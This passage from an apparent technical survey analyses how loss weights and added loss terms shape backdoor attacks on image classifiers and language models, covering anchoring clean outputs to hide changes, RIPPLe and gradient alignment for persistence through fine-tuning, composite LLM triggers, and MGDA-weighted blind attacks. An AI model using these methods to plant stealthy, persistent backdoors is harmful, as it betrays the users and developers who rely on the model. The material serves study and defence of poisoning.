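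Here n is the number of examples, γ* is the maximum margin, and M limits how large or small a weight can be. The vector p* gives each example's contribution to the maximum-margin boundary, and the D_KL term measures how far the weights w are from p*. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how fast training converges but not which boundary it converges to. Putting more weight on examples near the boundary can speed up convergence, but it is slow whatever the weights are. Halving a bound reached after 1,000 steps takes a million steps.

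Xu and colleagues show that if no linear boundary separates the data, the weights permanently determine part of the solution. Early stopping and strong regularization also keep the weights relevant, because both prevent the parameters from growing without limit.

Their result for nonlinear networks is weaker. As the regularization shrinks to zero, the best solutions under different weights reach the same margin. But two networks with the same margin on the training data can still classify new triggered inputs differently, so this does not prove that they would have the same ASR.

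Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to the loss function rather than the size of the network. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as confidence grows, and they show that losses that fall more slowly, as an inverse power of confidence, restore the effect of the weights. In the one-number example, replacing e^(−m) with 1/m, where m is the confidence, puts the boundary for λ = 100 at 0.09 for every value of k.

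In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with seven weightings and three networks for each. By about the 230th pass, the networks labelled half of the test images "dog" under every weighting. L2 regularization again restored some of the effect, but only when the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs. When one class outnumbered the other by up to 16 to 1, weighting made no difference with or without regularization. Poisoned examples are usually a small minority, so the unequal case may be more relevant to backdoors. Vo suspects that the varying size of the training set affected this result and calls for more experiments. Vo also tested whether networks could tell animals (cats and dogs) from vehicles (cars and trucks) when the mix within a class, such as the ratio of cats to dogs, differed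 between training and test data. Every model scored about 50% on this two-way choice, so the test provides little evidence about weighting.

### A direct test on backdoors

None of these experiments involved a backdoor, so applying their results to λ is an inference. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) ran the closest direct test in *Backdoor Learning Curves*. They multiplied the backdoor loss by a factor β between 0 and 1. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary poisoned classifier, so β most likely acts as the per-example weight w. They fine-tuned two pretrained image classifiers for 10 or 50 passes and reported how steeply the loss on triggered test images fell as β rose from zero.

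Converting their slopes back into losses shows how much a small weight reduces the loss. The table gives this reduction as a percentage of the reduction at β = 1.

| Network | Poisoning rate | β = 0.01, 10 passes | β = 0.01, 50 passes | β = 0.1, 10 passes | β = 0.1, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 22% | 52% | 77% | 72% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 18% | 48% | 67% | 98% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 24% | 78% | 80% | 98% |
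| ResNet-50 | 15% | 23% | 75% | 79% | 98% |

A weight of 0.01 achieves more than twice as large a share of the reduction with 50 passes as with 10. In three of the four cases, a weight of 0.1 achieves almost as large a reduction as a weight of 1. These results fit the argument well, although rounding in the published slopes makes some of the figures for a weight of 0.01 uncertain by about five percentage points.

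The test does not cover weights above 1, which an attacker would use to strengthen a backdoor. It also measures loss rather than attack success rate (ASR). Even after 50 passes at β = 1, ResNet-18 had an ASR of only 53% with 5% poisoning, compared with 89% with 15% poisoning.

Cinà and colleagues also tested regularization on simpler classifiers. In their two-dimensional example, a strongly regularized classifier learned the backdoor only when the weight β was close to 1, while a weakly regularized one learned it at a low β. Regularization therefore increased the weight's effect, as it did in the experiment with cats and dogs.

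### How far real backdoors fit the argument

How soon the weight loses its effect depends on the trigger. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that, for six of the nine attacks it tested, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the training data. A larger weight would then multiply a gradient that has nearly vanished. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* identifies the same mechanism in linear models, where poisoned examples with a very strong trigger become so easy to classify that they stop influencing training.

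Other backdoors take much longer to learn. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes a baseline attack with many target classes. The network learned this backdoor only after about 70 passes through the training data, once it had begun to overfit, so stopping earlier prevented the backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022), the ASR stayed low for many steps and then rose abruptly when the training data included unlabelled images. If a sweep stops near such a jump, a weight that only slightly speeds up learning could change the ASR from near 0% to near 100%.

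Rare poisoned examples are another case where speed matters. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, it distinguished the common digits from each other by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it had learned all four about equally well by step 70. In their simplified model, the time needed to tell rare classes apart is inversely proportional to

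$$w\sqrt{n_c}$$

where w is the weight on each example and n_c is the number of examples in each rare class. A class with a hundredth as many examples as the others therefore takes ten times as long, and a weight of 10 removes the delay. The final solution is the same either way, because the model has enough capacity to fit every label. Poisoned examples share a label with ordinary ones, unlike the rare digits, so these numbers may not carry over exactly.

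If only the position of the examples mattered in the end, diluting a fixed set of poisoned examples would not weaken the backdoor. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) found this for models trained to match images with text. An attack with 300 poisoned examples worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. With 75, it worked in datasets of up to a million but was weaker at two and three million. As in Souly and colleagues' language models, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but only above some minimum.

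The assumption that the network has enough capacity to fit all its training data is more doubtful. According to *BackdoorBench* (2024), a poisoned CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled 99% of a clean sample at a poisoning rate of 5% but only 92% at 10%. If that network could not fit all its clean data, the weight could still affect which examples it got wrong. An attacker who trains only a small adapter, a set of parameters added to a frozen model, has even less capacity. No experiment here varies λ with adapters of different sizes, but *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses the related case of retraining only a network's last layer. Weighting helps there under some conditions, and less is needed when the classes are further apart. A trigger that the frozen layers already represent clearly should therefore need less weight than one they represent only faintly.

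Models that generate text or captions usually cannot reach zero loss on ordinary data, because a sentence can reasonably continue in many ways. Flickr8k, for example, has several captions for each image. A large model may memorise the captions after enough passes, but short fine-tuning stops well before that. The backdoor loss can still approach zero if the trigger is unmistakable and the output is fixed. If the model cannot tell triggered inputs from clean ones, λ still determines how often it produces the attacker's output.

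A network can fit its training data despite contradictory labels. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, and the weights still lost their effect, because the network could memorise the flipped examples. A stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" is even easier to fit, since the square distinguishes it from ordinary stop signs. The conflict is unavoidable only when the same input appears with both labels. This could happen with a natural trigger such as "Ed Wood", if the training data contain the same review once with its correct label and once with the attacker's. Training cannot then bring both losses to zero, so the weight determines which label the network predicts.

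### Which published sweeps fit

The theory predicts the faster convergence that Shen and colleagues saw at higher weights. It also predicts their LLaVA result, in which the ASR rose from 0% to 100% as the weight increased, if five passes were too few for the weight to lose its effect. In that case, longer training at a weight of 10 should raise the ASR. If it did not, the more likely explanation would be that the model could not separate images just above the concept threshold from those just below it.

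The plateaus are harder to attribute. Struppek and colleagues trained a text encoder to match embeddings, and losses of this kind can reach zero without the parameters growing indefinitely. If the encoder could satisfy both objectives, the weight would not affect the solution, as in the toy model with a separate parameter for the trigger, and the maximum-margin argument would not be needed to explain the plateau. Either cause could explain the plateaus of the object detectors FCOS and DINO. Repeating the sweeps with different training lengths would help tell the two causes apart, because a plateau caused by long training should widen as training continues.

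The argument cannot explain the collapse at high weights. It implies that a heavily weighted run should eventually reach the same solution as the others, and the cat and dog classifiers kept their accuracy even at 256:1. But Xu and colleagues' proof holds only if the learning rate is small enough for the curvature of the weighted loss. A large λ can increase that curvature enough to make training unstable at a previously safe learning rate, and the network then never reaches the long, stable phase that the argument applies to.

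## Added loss terms that preserve clean behaviour

The clean loss rewards correct labels on ordinary inputs. A model trained with this loss can keep its accuracy and still change many individual predictions, because new mistakes can cancel out new successes. In *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) took a clean CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.72% accuracy and trained it further on the full dataset plus poisoned images. Its accuracy afterwards was 94.79%, but the correlation between the two models' successes on individual images was only 0.739. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, this correlation implies that roughly 130 of the 10,000 test images went from wrong to right and about as many from right to wrong. Some of these changes would probably occur in any further training, even without a backdoor.

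Someone who compares a downloaded model's outputs with the original's could notice such changes. Correct labels also tell the attacker little about the original model's behaviour when clean data are scarce, and they do not protect the backdoor if somebody else trains the model later. Researchers have added loss terms for each of these problems. (Attackers can also add terms that make a backdoor harder to detect.)

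### Matching the original model's outputs

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, replaced the correct label with the original model's own prediction. For an ordinary input x, a triggered input x* with target y*, and original parameters θ₀, their loss is

$$J = L\big(F_\theta(x^*),\,y^*\big) + c\,L\big(F_\theta(x),\,F_{\theta_0}(x)\big)$$

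The second term uses the original model's predictions as targets, including its mistakes. Garg and colleagues write λ for c, but c multiplies the clean term, so it equals 1/λ in the notation above. Their training set has one triggered copy of every ordinary example, so c = 1 gives the backdoor an effective share of 50%. The utility loss that Struppek and colleagues used for their text encoder is also an output-matching term.

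Garg and colleagues also limited how far the parameters could move. After each update, they moved any parameter more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. The table shows their results for a film-review classifier and a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. Backdoor accuracy here includes test inputs that already belong to the target class, so it starts at about 50% for the reviews and 10% for the images.

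| Model | ε | Clean accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Original model | 79.96% | – |
| | 0.001 | 79.60% | 52.05% |
| | 0.005 | 72.76% | 72.08% |
| | 0.01 | 75.77% | 92.48% |
| | 0.1 | 78.87% | 100% |
| | No limit | 79.76% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Original model | 91.48% | – |
| | 0.002 | 86.82% | 18.11% |
| | 0.005 | 87.27% | 90.62% |
| | 0.01 | 89.76% | 99.78% |
| | No limit | 90.21% | 99.98% |

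Small parameter changes are enough for a working backdoor, but tightly limiting those changes does not preserve clean behaviour. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 4.7 points under the tightest limit, and the backdoor hardly worked. Without a limit, clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points and the backdoor nearly always worked. The toy model in which φ could not rise above 0.5 behaves similarly, because the shared parameter must supply whatever φ cannot. Garg and colleagues suggest that a looser limit makes it easier for training to find parameters that serve both objectives.

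As c increased from 0.001 to 1,000 on the film reviews with ε = 0.01, clean accuracy rose and backdoor accuracy fell, as expected. But at that ε, the limit itself was forcing the objectives to compete. The weight c may matter much less with ε = 0.1, where c = 1 already gave 78.87% clean accuracy and 100% backdoor accuracy.

These experiments do not show whether matching the original model's predictions works better than training on the correct labels, because no run used the correct labels instead. The attacked models also did not always match the original's predictions. When classifying sentences as subjective or objective, one attacked model scored up to 89.96%, compared with 88.01% for the original, so some of its predictions must have differed.

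### Anchoring the logits

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Zhang and colleagues penalised changes in these scores on clean data. If s_i(θ₀, x) is the original logit for class i, their anchoring loss and total loss are

$$L_{anchor} = \sum_i \big(s_i(\theta,x)-s_i(\theta_0,x)\big)^2$$

$$J = \frac{1}{1+a}\,L_{mix} + \frac{a}{1+a}\,L_{anchor}$$

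L_mix is the ordinary training loss on a mixture of clean examples with their usual labels and poisoned examples with the attacker's labels. The coefficient a, which Zhang and colleagues call λ, is the weight of the anchoring term relative to the whole mixture. Raising a therefore also reduces the backdoor's relative weight. If a share p of the mixture is poisoned, the effective share of the poisoned examples is p/(1 + a), so with a = 5 it is a sixth of p.

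They proved that, for small changes, half the anchoring loss is an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new output probabilities. This divergence is zero only when the probabilities are identical, so a small anchoring loss means the outputs have barely changed.

They tested anchoring with little data, giving the attacker a trained clean model and either 640 images or 64 sentences. Each pair in the table shows the result without anchoring, then with it.

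| Dataset | a | Original accuracy | Clean accuracy | ASR | Mean squared logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 94.72% | 93.58%, 94.41% | 97.63%, 97.28% | 1.387, 0.356 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 78.79% | 75.90%, 78.30% | 96.30%, 94.10% | 0.699, 0.216 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.1 | 66.27% | 53.39%, 55.42% | 90.05%, 88.39% | 0.678, 0.567 |
| IMDb reviews | 1 | 93.59% | 78.91%, 84.85% | 99.96%, 99.88% | 3.054, 1.540 |
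| SST-2 reviews | 0.02 | 92.32% | 87.61%, 88.53% | 99.77%, 99.66% | 1.579, 0.570 |

On all five datasets, anchoring improved clean accuracy and lowered the attack success rate by at most 2.2 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, the anchored model was still almost 11 points less accurate than the original, although the chosen weight was small.

Keeping the parameters close to their original values worked less well than keeping the outputs close. With a penalty on the size of the parameter change, the CIFAR-10 model's parameters moved a distance of 0.879, compared with 1.331 under anchoring, but its mean squared logit change was 1.158, more than three times that under anchoring. Matching the outputs of a separately trained network of the same design, instead of those of the original model, gave a mean squared logit change of 0.798, because the two networks' outputs already differed.

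The matching terms of Garg and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues apply only to clean inputs. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) uses α to divide the weight between cross-entropy and an output-matching term, which it also applies only to clean samples. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025), by contrast, a network learns partly from labels and partly by imitating a clean "teacher" network, on triggered images as well as clean ones. As the weight on imitation rose, clean accuracy improved, but a traditional backdoor's ASR fell from close to 100% to nearly zero, because the teacher did not respond to the trigger.

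*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a defence for language models, offers indirect evidence that training on full output distributions constrains a model more than training on single answers. The defended models handled unfamiliar attacks better when training matched the whole distribution of harmless outputs than when it used cross-entropy on harmless text. The paper tentatively suggests this is because the distribution is a more demanding target. Nobody has shown that matching the distribution would similarly improve an attacker's clean loss term.

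### How small a change can carry a backdoor

Zhang and colleagues also explain why a backdoored model can lie so close to the clean one. Suppose that θ₀ minimises the clean loss, so that its gradient there is zero. Let g be the gradient of the backdoor loss at θ₀, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Training on L_c + λL_b moves the parameters by some δ to a point where the two gradients balance:

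$$\nabla L_c(\theta_0+\delta) + \lambda\,\nabla L_b(\theta_0+\delta) = 0$$

For a small δ, the first gradient is about Hδ and the second is about g, so

$$\delta \approx -\lambda H^{-1}g$$

Substituting this into the two losses gives

$$\Delta L_c \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{T}H\delta = \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,g^{T}H^{-1}g, \qquad \Delta L_b \approx g^{T}\delta = -\lambda\,g^{T}H^{-1}g$$

In their version, λ is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, as it is for a single average with w = 1.

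When the backdoor loss is added with a small weight λ, it falls in proportion to λ, but the clean loss rises only in proportion to λ². The clean loss has no first-order term because training has already brought it to a minimum. Let g be the gradient of the backdoor loss and H the Hessian of the clean loss, both at that minimum. If gᵀH⁻¹g is 100, then λ = 0.01 lowers the backdoor loss by about 1 and raises the clean loss by about 0.005.

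The length of the change needed to lower the backdoor loss by an amount D is about

$$\|\delta\| \approx \frac{D}{\|g\|\cos\omega}$$

where ω is the angle between g and H⁻¹g. The change is small if the backdoor gradient is large and points in a direction in which the clean loss hardly curves. For a simple linear classifier, this means placing a strong trigger on features that vary little in ordinary data, such as a blank corner of an image or a rare word. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the distribution of the data. The parameter φ in the earlier toy model is the extreme case, since the clean loss does not curve in its direction at all. H then has no inverse, and the backdoor costs nothing.

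The approximation holds only for small changes. In the one-parameter model it gives θ = λ, while the exact answer is θ = λ/(1 + λ). These are close at λ = 0.1 (0.1 and 0.091) but not at λ = 1 (1 and 0.5). Training a real backdoor may require reducing a loss from several units to almost zero, and g can change a great deal in the process. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why a backdoor can have little effect on clean behaviour than for predicting the size of that effect.

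Training may not reach a poisoned solution near the clean model, even when one exists. With the full CIFAR-10 dataset, poisoned training ended at a distance of 2.1 from the clean model when it started from that model, and 44 when it started from random parameters.

### Negative examples in composite backdoors

A backdoored model may also need to behave normally when only part of the trigger is present. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, used triggers made of two words, one in the instruction and the other in the text the model processes. The backdoor should activate only when both words are present in the right places. A model trained only on complete triggers may learn to respond to either word alone, which an ordinary accuracy test could easily miss.

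They therefore added "negative" examples, which contain an incomplete or misplaced trigger but keep the correct output. Their objective is

$$J = L_{clean} + L_{positive} + L_{negative}$$

where the positive examples carry the full trigger and the attacker's output. The formula has no explicit weights. Instead, a ratio α sets the number of negative examples of each kind for every positive one.

The printed formula averages each loss separately, so the number of negative examples would not affect their weight. If the code averages over the combined dataset, as seems more likely, α acts as a weight. For example, if the attacker adds positive examples equal to 3% of the original training set and uses five kinds of negative example, the negatives make up 15/118 (12.7%) of the combined dataset with α = 1 and 7.5/110.5 (6.8%) with α = 0.5.

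The number of negatives had a large effect on a six-billion-parameter emotion classifier. With 3% positive examples and α = 0.5, the instruction word alone triggered the backdoor in 35.11% of test cases. With α = 1, this fell to 3.44%, and the complete trigger worked in 96.17% of cases. Huang and colleagues found that more negatives can slightly lower the ASR and that raising α above 1 brought little further improvement.

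The kind of negative example also mattered. Their first version used only prompts with a single trigger word as negative examples, and the backdoor still activated when both words appeared in the same part of the prompt. They then added three more kinds, with both words in the wrong places. A trigger spread over n parts of a prompt has 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete versions, not counting those with misplaced words, so a five-part trigger has 30.

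For a 30-billion-parameter model, the ASR was 96.53% with 3% positive examples, fell to 50.27% with 5%, then rose to 100% with 10%. Huang and colleagues speculate that the model sometimes overlearns the negative examples. But the ratio of positives to negatives was the same in all three runs, so that ratio alone cannot explain the differences in ASR.

### RIPPLe and later fine-tuning

People who download a language model often fine-tune it on their own clean data, which can erase a backdoor. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, designed a penalty called RIPPLe (Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning) to make the backdoor survive. The derivation considers one step of the victim's training. With learning rate η, this step changes θ to θ − η∇L_c(θ), where L_c is now the victim's clean loss. A first-order expansion of the backdoor loss gives

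$$L_b(\theta-\eta\nabla L_c) - L_b(\theta) = -\eta\,\nabla L_b^{T}\nabla L_c + \text{terms of order } \eta^2$$

The victim's step therefore weakens the backdoor if the inner product of the two gradients is negative and strengthens it if the inner product is positive. In the one-parameter model at θ = 0.5, the gradients are 0.5 and −0.5, so their inner product is −0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives a rise of 0.025 in the backdoor loss, and the exact rise is 0.02625.

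RIPPLe penalises negative inner products during the attacker's training:

$$J = L_b + r\,\max\!\big(0,\,-\nabla L_b^{T}\nabla L_c\big)$$

The coefficient r, which Kurita and colleagues write as λ, is not a loss weight in the usual sense because the clean loss enters the formula only through its gradient. Setting r to zero gives ordinary training on the poisoned data, in which half the examples carry a trigger. A positive r adds a penalty when the gradients of the poisoned and clean losses conflict and has no effect when they agree. An attacker without the victim's data can approximate the clean gradient using a similar public dataset.

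The attack targeted BERT, which the victim then fine-tuned to classify film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. Attack success rate (ASR) is measured here only on negative reviews that the trigger should make the model label as positive. An unpoisoned model labelled 4.2% of these as positive and had a clean accuracy of 92.9%.

| Attacker's data | ASR, ordinary poisoning | ASR, RIPPLe | Clean accuracy, ordinary poisoning | Clean accuracy, RIPPLe |
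|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% | 100% | 91.5% | 93.1% |
| Yelp | 100% | 100% | 90.8% | 92.4% |
| Amazon | 100% | 100% | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| IMDb | 14.5% | 99.8% | 83.1% | 92.7% |

In three of the four cases, the ordinary backdoor survived without RIPPLe, which improved only the clean accuracy. With IMDb data, RIPPLe considerably improved both clean accuracy and the backdoor's survival. However, the published settings list 5,000 training steps for RIPPLe and 1,250 for ordinary poisoning, so the penalty may not account for the entire gap.

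The derivation covers a single small step, while fine-tuning takes many, and the gradients change between steps. The penalty is also small when the backdoor loss is near zero, because the gradient of that loss is then small whatever its direction. The terms of order η² may then determine whether the backdoor lasts. When the victim used a learning rate 2.5 times as high and smaller batches, RIPPLe's ASR fell to 50.5% with SST-2 data and 29.6% with IMDb data. With Yelp and Amazon data it fell to 14.3% and 10.3%, lower than the 25.5% and 14.7% for ordinary poisoning.

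The penalty can also prevent the attack altogether. For a spam filter, the value r = 0.1 used in the other experiments stopped the model from learning the backdoor, so Kurita and colleagues reduced it to 0.00001. Even then, with full access to the victim's data, RIPPLe let only 0.4% of triggered spam through, the same as an unpoisoned filter. Ordinary poisoning let 97.1% through but cut the filter's F1 score, which combines missed spam and false alarms, from 99.0 to 41.0. Starting RIPPLe from altered word representations for the trigger let 57.8% through and kept the F1 score at 98.8.

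### Persistence in recent models

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) applies gradient alignment to larger models, optimising the trigger to align the gradients of the backdoor and clean losses. It argues that later fine-tuning then keeps the backdoor loss below a bound, and may strengthen the backdoor, as long as the clean loss does not rise. As with RIPPLe, the initial alignment is most informative if fine-tuning does not change the parameters much.

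Whether an attacker needs a persistence term now depends heavily on how the victim fine-tunes. Many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) planted backdoors in three language models without a persistence term, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. Across 18 combinations of model, trigger and task, the ASR after LoRA was never below 84% and was usually close to 100%, so a persistence term could add little. After full fine-tuning, the ASR ranged from 9% to 100%, which leaves more room for a persistence term to help, but they did not test RIPPLe.

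In their full fine-tuning tests, a rare-word backdoor in a larger version of BERT kept an ASR of 77.63% with IMDb as the attacker's data and SST-2 as the victim's, compared with the 14.5% that Kurita and colleagues reported for ordinary poisoning. The two studies used different poisoned data and training settings, so model size alone may not explain the difference. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where input length is the trigger, fine-tuning on an unrelated news-classification task cut the ASR to about 40%. The model reached 91.55% accuracy on that task, compared with 91.68% when the same fine-tuning started from a clean model.

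### Another weight to set

Each added term gives the attacker another ratio to choose. Trying five values for each of two ratios takes 25 training runs, compared with five for a single ratio. Values that work well in one setting do not reliably work in another. The anchoring weights in Zhang and colleagues' main results range from 0.02 to 5, and the RIPPLe coefficient had to be 10,000 times smaller for the spam filter.

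The best anchoring weight also depends on the attacker's priorities. Zhang and colleagues found that too large a weight reduces the attack success rate (ASR), and they recommend the weight that gives the highest sum of clean accuracy and ASR. On CIFAR-100, anchoring raised clean accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered ASR by 2.2 points, a net gain of 0.2 points by that measure. An attacker who needed the trigger to work every time would choose a smaller weight. Some methods instead adjust the weight of a consistency term during training.

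## Weights computed during training

In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack, the attacker supplies only the loss code, so they cannot find a suitable loss weight by trial and error. But they know the task, the likely network designs and the general kind of data, which is enough to write code that creates triggered inputs and sets the weights during the victim's training.

For each batch, the attack code makes triggered versions of the inputs and computes the clean loss L_c and the backdoor loss L_b. It returns α_c L_c + α_b L_b to the victim's training code, which uses it as an ordinary loss. The weights α_c and α_b come from the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), a general method for training on several losses at once.

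### How MGDA sets the weights

Let g_i be the gradient of the i-th loss. MGDA looks for the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\alpha_i = 1,\;\; \alpha_i \ge 0$$

With two losses, the possible combined gradients lie on the straight line segment between g_c and g_b, and MGDA picks the point of that segment closest to the origin. This gives

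$$\alpha_b = \frac{g_c\cdot(g_c-g_b)}{\|g_c-g_b\|^2}, \qquad \alpha_c = 1-\alpha_b$$

with α_b set to 0 or 1 if the formula goes outside that range. For more than two losses, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use an iterative method, the Frank–Wolfe optimiser, which needs each gradient only once.

Suppose the clean gradient is (3, 0) and the backdoor gradient is (−1, 1). Their difference is (4, −1), which has squared length 17, and the clean gradient's inner product with that difference is 12. The backdoor loss therefore gets weight 12/17 and the clean loss 5/17. The table compares these weights with equal weights for a small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η.

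| Clean weight | Backdoor weight | Combined gradient | Change in clean loss | Change in backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | (1, 0.5) | −3η | +0.5η |
| 5/17 | 12/17 | (0.18, 0.71) | −0.53η | −0.53η |

With equal weights, the longer clean gradient dominates, and the step increases the backdoor loss. With MGDA's weights, both losses fall by the same amount. This happens whenever the point closest to the origin lies strictly inside the segment between the two gradients, because the combined gradient then has the same inner product with both.

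MGDA's choice corresponds to λ = 12/5 = 2.4. The combined gradient for a general λ is proportional to (3 − λ, λ), and in this example both losses fall for any λ between 1.5 and 3. A fixed weight of 2 would therefore also have reduced both losses on this step. Whether computing the weights is worthwhile depends on how much this range moves during training and differs between models.

The guarantee that both losses fall also assumes plain gradient descent, but the attack does not change the victim's optimiser. Adam's first step has nearly the same size for every parameter, so in the example it would move both parameters down by η. To first order, the clean loss would fall by 3η and the backdoor loss would not change. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used Adam or a close variant in most of their experiments, so MGDA's guarantee alone does not explain why those attacks succeeded.

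### Where MGDA stops

If the shortest combined gradient has length zero, no small step lowers both losses, and MGDA stops. This is a Pareto critical point, but the method has no rule for choosing among such points. In the earlier model with one shared parameter, every θ from 0 to 1 is Pareto critical. From θ = 2, MGDA puts all the weight on the backdoor loss and stops at θ = 1, with a perfect backdoor and a clean loss of 0.5. From θ = −1, it stops at θ = 0, where the clean task is perfect and the backdoor loss is 0.5. A fixed λ would lead to the same θ from both starting points.

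MGDA can do even worse when it starts from a well-trained clean model. In the model with a second parameter φ that affects only triggered inputs, a backdoor can be learned without increasing the clean loss. But at θ = φ = 0 the clean gradient is exactly zero, so MGDA gives the clean loss all the weight and the parameters never change.

Real gradients come from random batches and are never exactly zero, but MGDA still favors the shorter gradient, as it does in this example. When two gradients are perpendicular, MGDA weights them in inverse proportion to their squared lengths, so a backdoor gradient a tenth as long as the clean one gets 100 times the weight. The shorter gradient often belongs to the task the network has already learned. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues note in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) that in practice implementations first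 rescale each gradient using its length and the current loss. If they used length alone, MGDA would weight two rescaled gradients equally. In the example, this amounts to λ = 2.12, which still lowers both losses.

### What the blind attacks achieved

The Ed Wood backdoor came from this method. So did the following attacks, which used an 18-layer network each time.

| Main task | Trigger | Main accuracy, before and after | Backdoor accuracy, before and after |
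|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Nine-pixel pattern | 69.1%, 69.1% | 0%, 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Single pixel | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Toy in the scene | 69.1%, 68.7% | 0%, 99% |
| Counting faces, fine-tuned | Single pixel | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |

In the ImageNet attacks, the network labels any picture containing the trigger as "hen". The backdoor in the face counter is much harder, because the trigger switches the network from counting faces to recognising four particular people. More than 22,000 training photographs show none of the four, so an unweighted average of the backdoor loss would mostly reward the answer "nobody". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov divided each example's loss by the number of examples with the same backdoor label, which gives every label the same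 total weight. MGDA does not compute this second re-weighting, which applies within the backdoor loss.

The fine-tuning results also show that the stalling in the toy model need not occur in practice, since those runs started from trained clean models. But the table doesn't include fixed-weight versions of the attacks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared fixed weights with computed ones on a network that reads two-digit numbers.

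Each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the network normally outputs the number they form. One trigger makes it output the sum of the digits and another their product, so for an image of 73 it outputs 10 or 21. Training has to balance three losses, one for the normal task and one for each trigger.

| Loss computation | Main accuracy | Product backdoor | Sum backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
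| No backdoor | 95.76% | 0.99% | 9.59% |
| Fixed weight of 0.33 on each loss | 94.48% | 94.03% | 93.13% |
| MGDA | 96.04% | 95.47% | 95.17% |

MGDA did better on all three tasks. The paper's text reports an advantage of at least 3% in main accuracy, but the figures in its own table differ by 1.56 percentage points. The gains on the backdoors are 1.44 and 2.04 points. The table has one figure per method and no measure of spread. MGDA's model was also 0.28 points more accurate than the model with no backdoor, which may be a benefit of the extra tasks or may just be variation between runs.

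A single fixed setting is not enough evidence that fixed weights are worse in general. With 0.33 on each loss, the two backdoors together get 67% of the weight, twice the main task's share. Someone who cared about main-task accuracy would naturally try giving that task at least half. The setting also slows learning on the main task, because under the plain gradient descent used here, a weight of 0.33 makes the steps on the main loss a third as long as in ordinary training. Training lasted only ten passes through the data, so a longer run or a higher learning rate might have closed some of the gap.

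It is also odd that the fixed weights lost on every task, because the minimum of a weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. If accuracy follows loss here, the fixed-weight run had not reached the minimum of its own objective. MGDA's advantage would then come from how training proceeded and not from a balance that fixed weights cannot express. (Test accuracy can differ from training loss, so this is an inference.)

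In a second, more informative comparison, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained the two-digit network by replacing a fixed fraction of each batch with triggered inputs. They report that MGDA outperformed every fraction they tried. When the loss is a single average over the batch, varying this fraction is roughly like varying fixed loss weights. The match is imperfect because the triggered inputs replace clean ones, so a higher fraction reduces both the amount of clean data in each step and the weight on it.

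### The cost of computing weights

For each batch, ordinary training makes one forward pass through the network to compute the outputs and one backward pass to compute the gradient. With two losses, the attack adds a forward pass for the triggered inputs and two backward passes to compute the separate gradients. It also needs more memory because each forward pass stores intermediate results for the backward pass.

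The code can avoid most of this extra computation. It can reuse a set of loss weights for many batches, which removes the extra backward passes in between. It can also start the attack only when the main task is nearly learned, as it did when training on ImageNet from scratch. The backdoor loss then has a weight of zero until the attack starts and a computed weight afterwards.

A third way is to attack only some batches. On the film reviews, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov replaced half the inputs in a tenth of the batches, or about 5% of all inputs. Depending on the training settings, main-task accuracy was 90.4% to 91.2%, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% without an attack. The backdoor loss was enough even when used this rarely, which suggests that simple backdoors do not need a carefully chosen weight at every step.

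### A weight that follows performance

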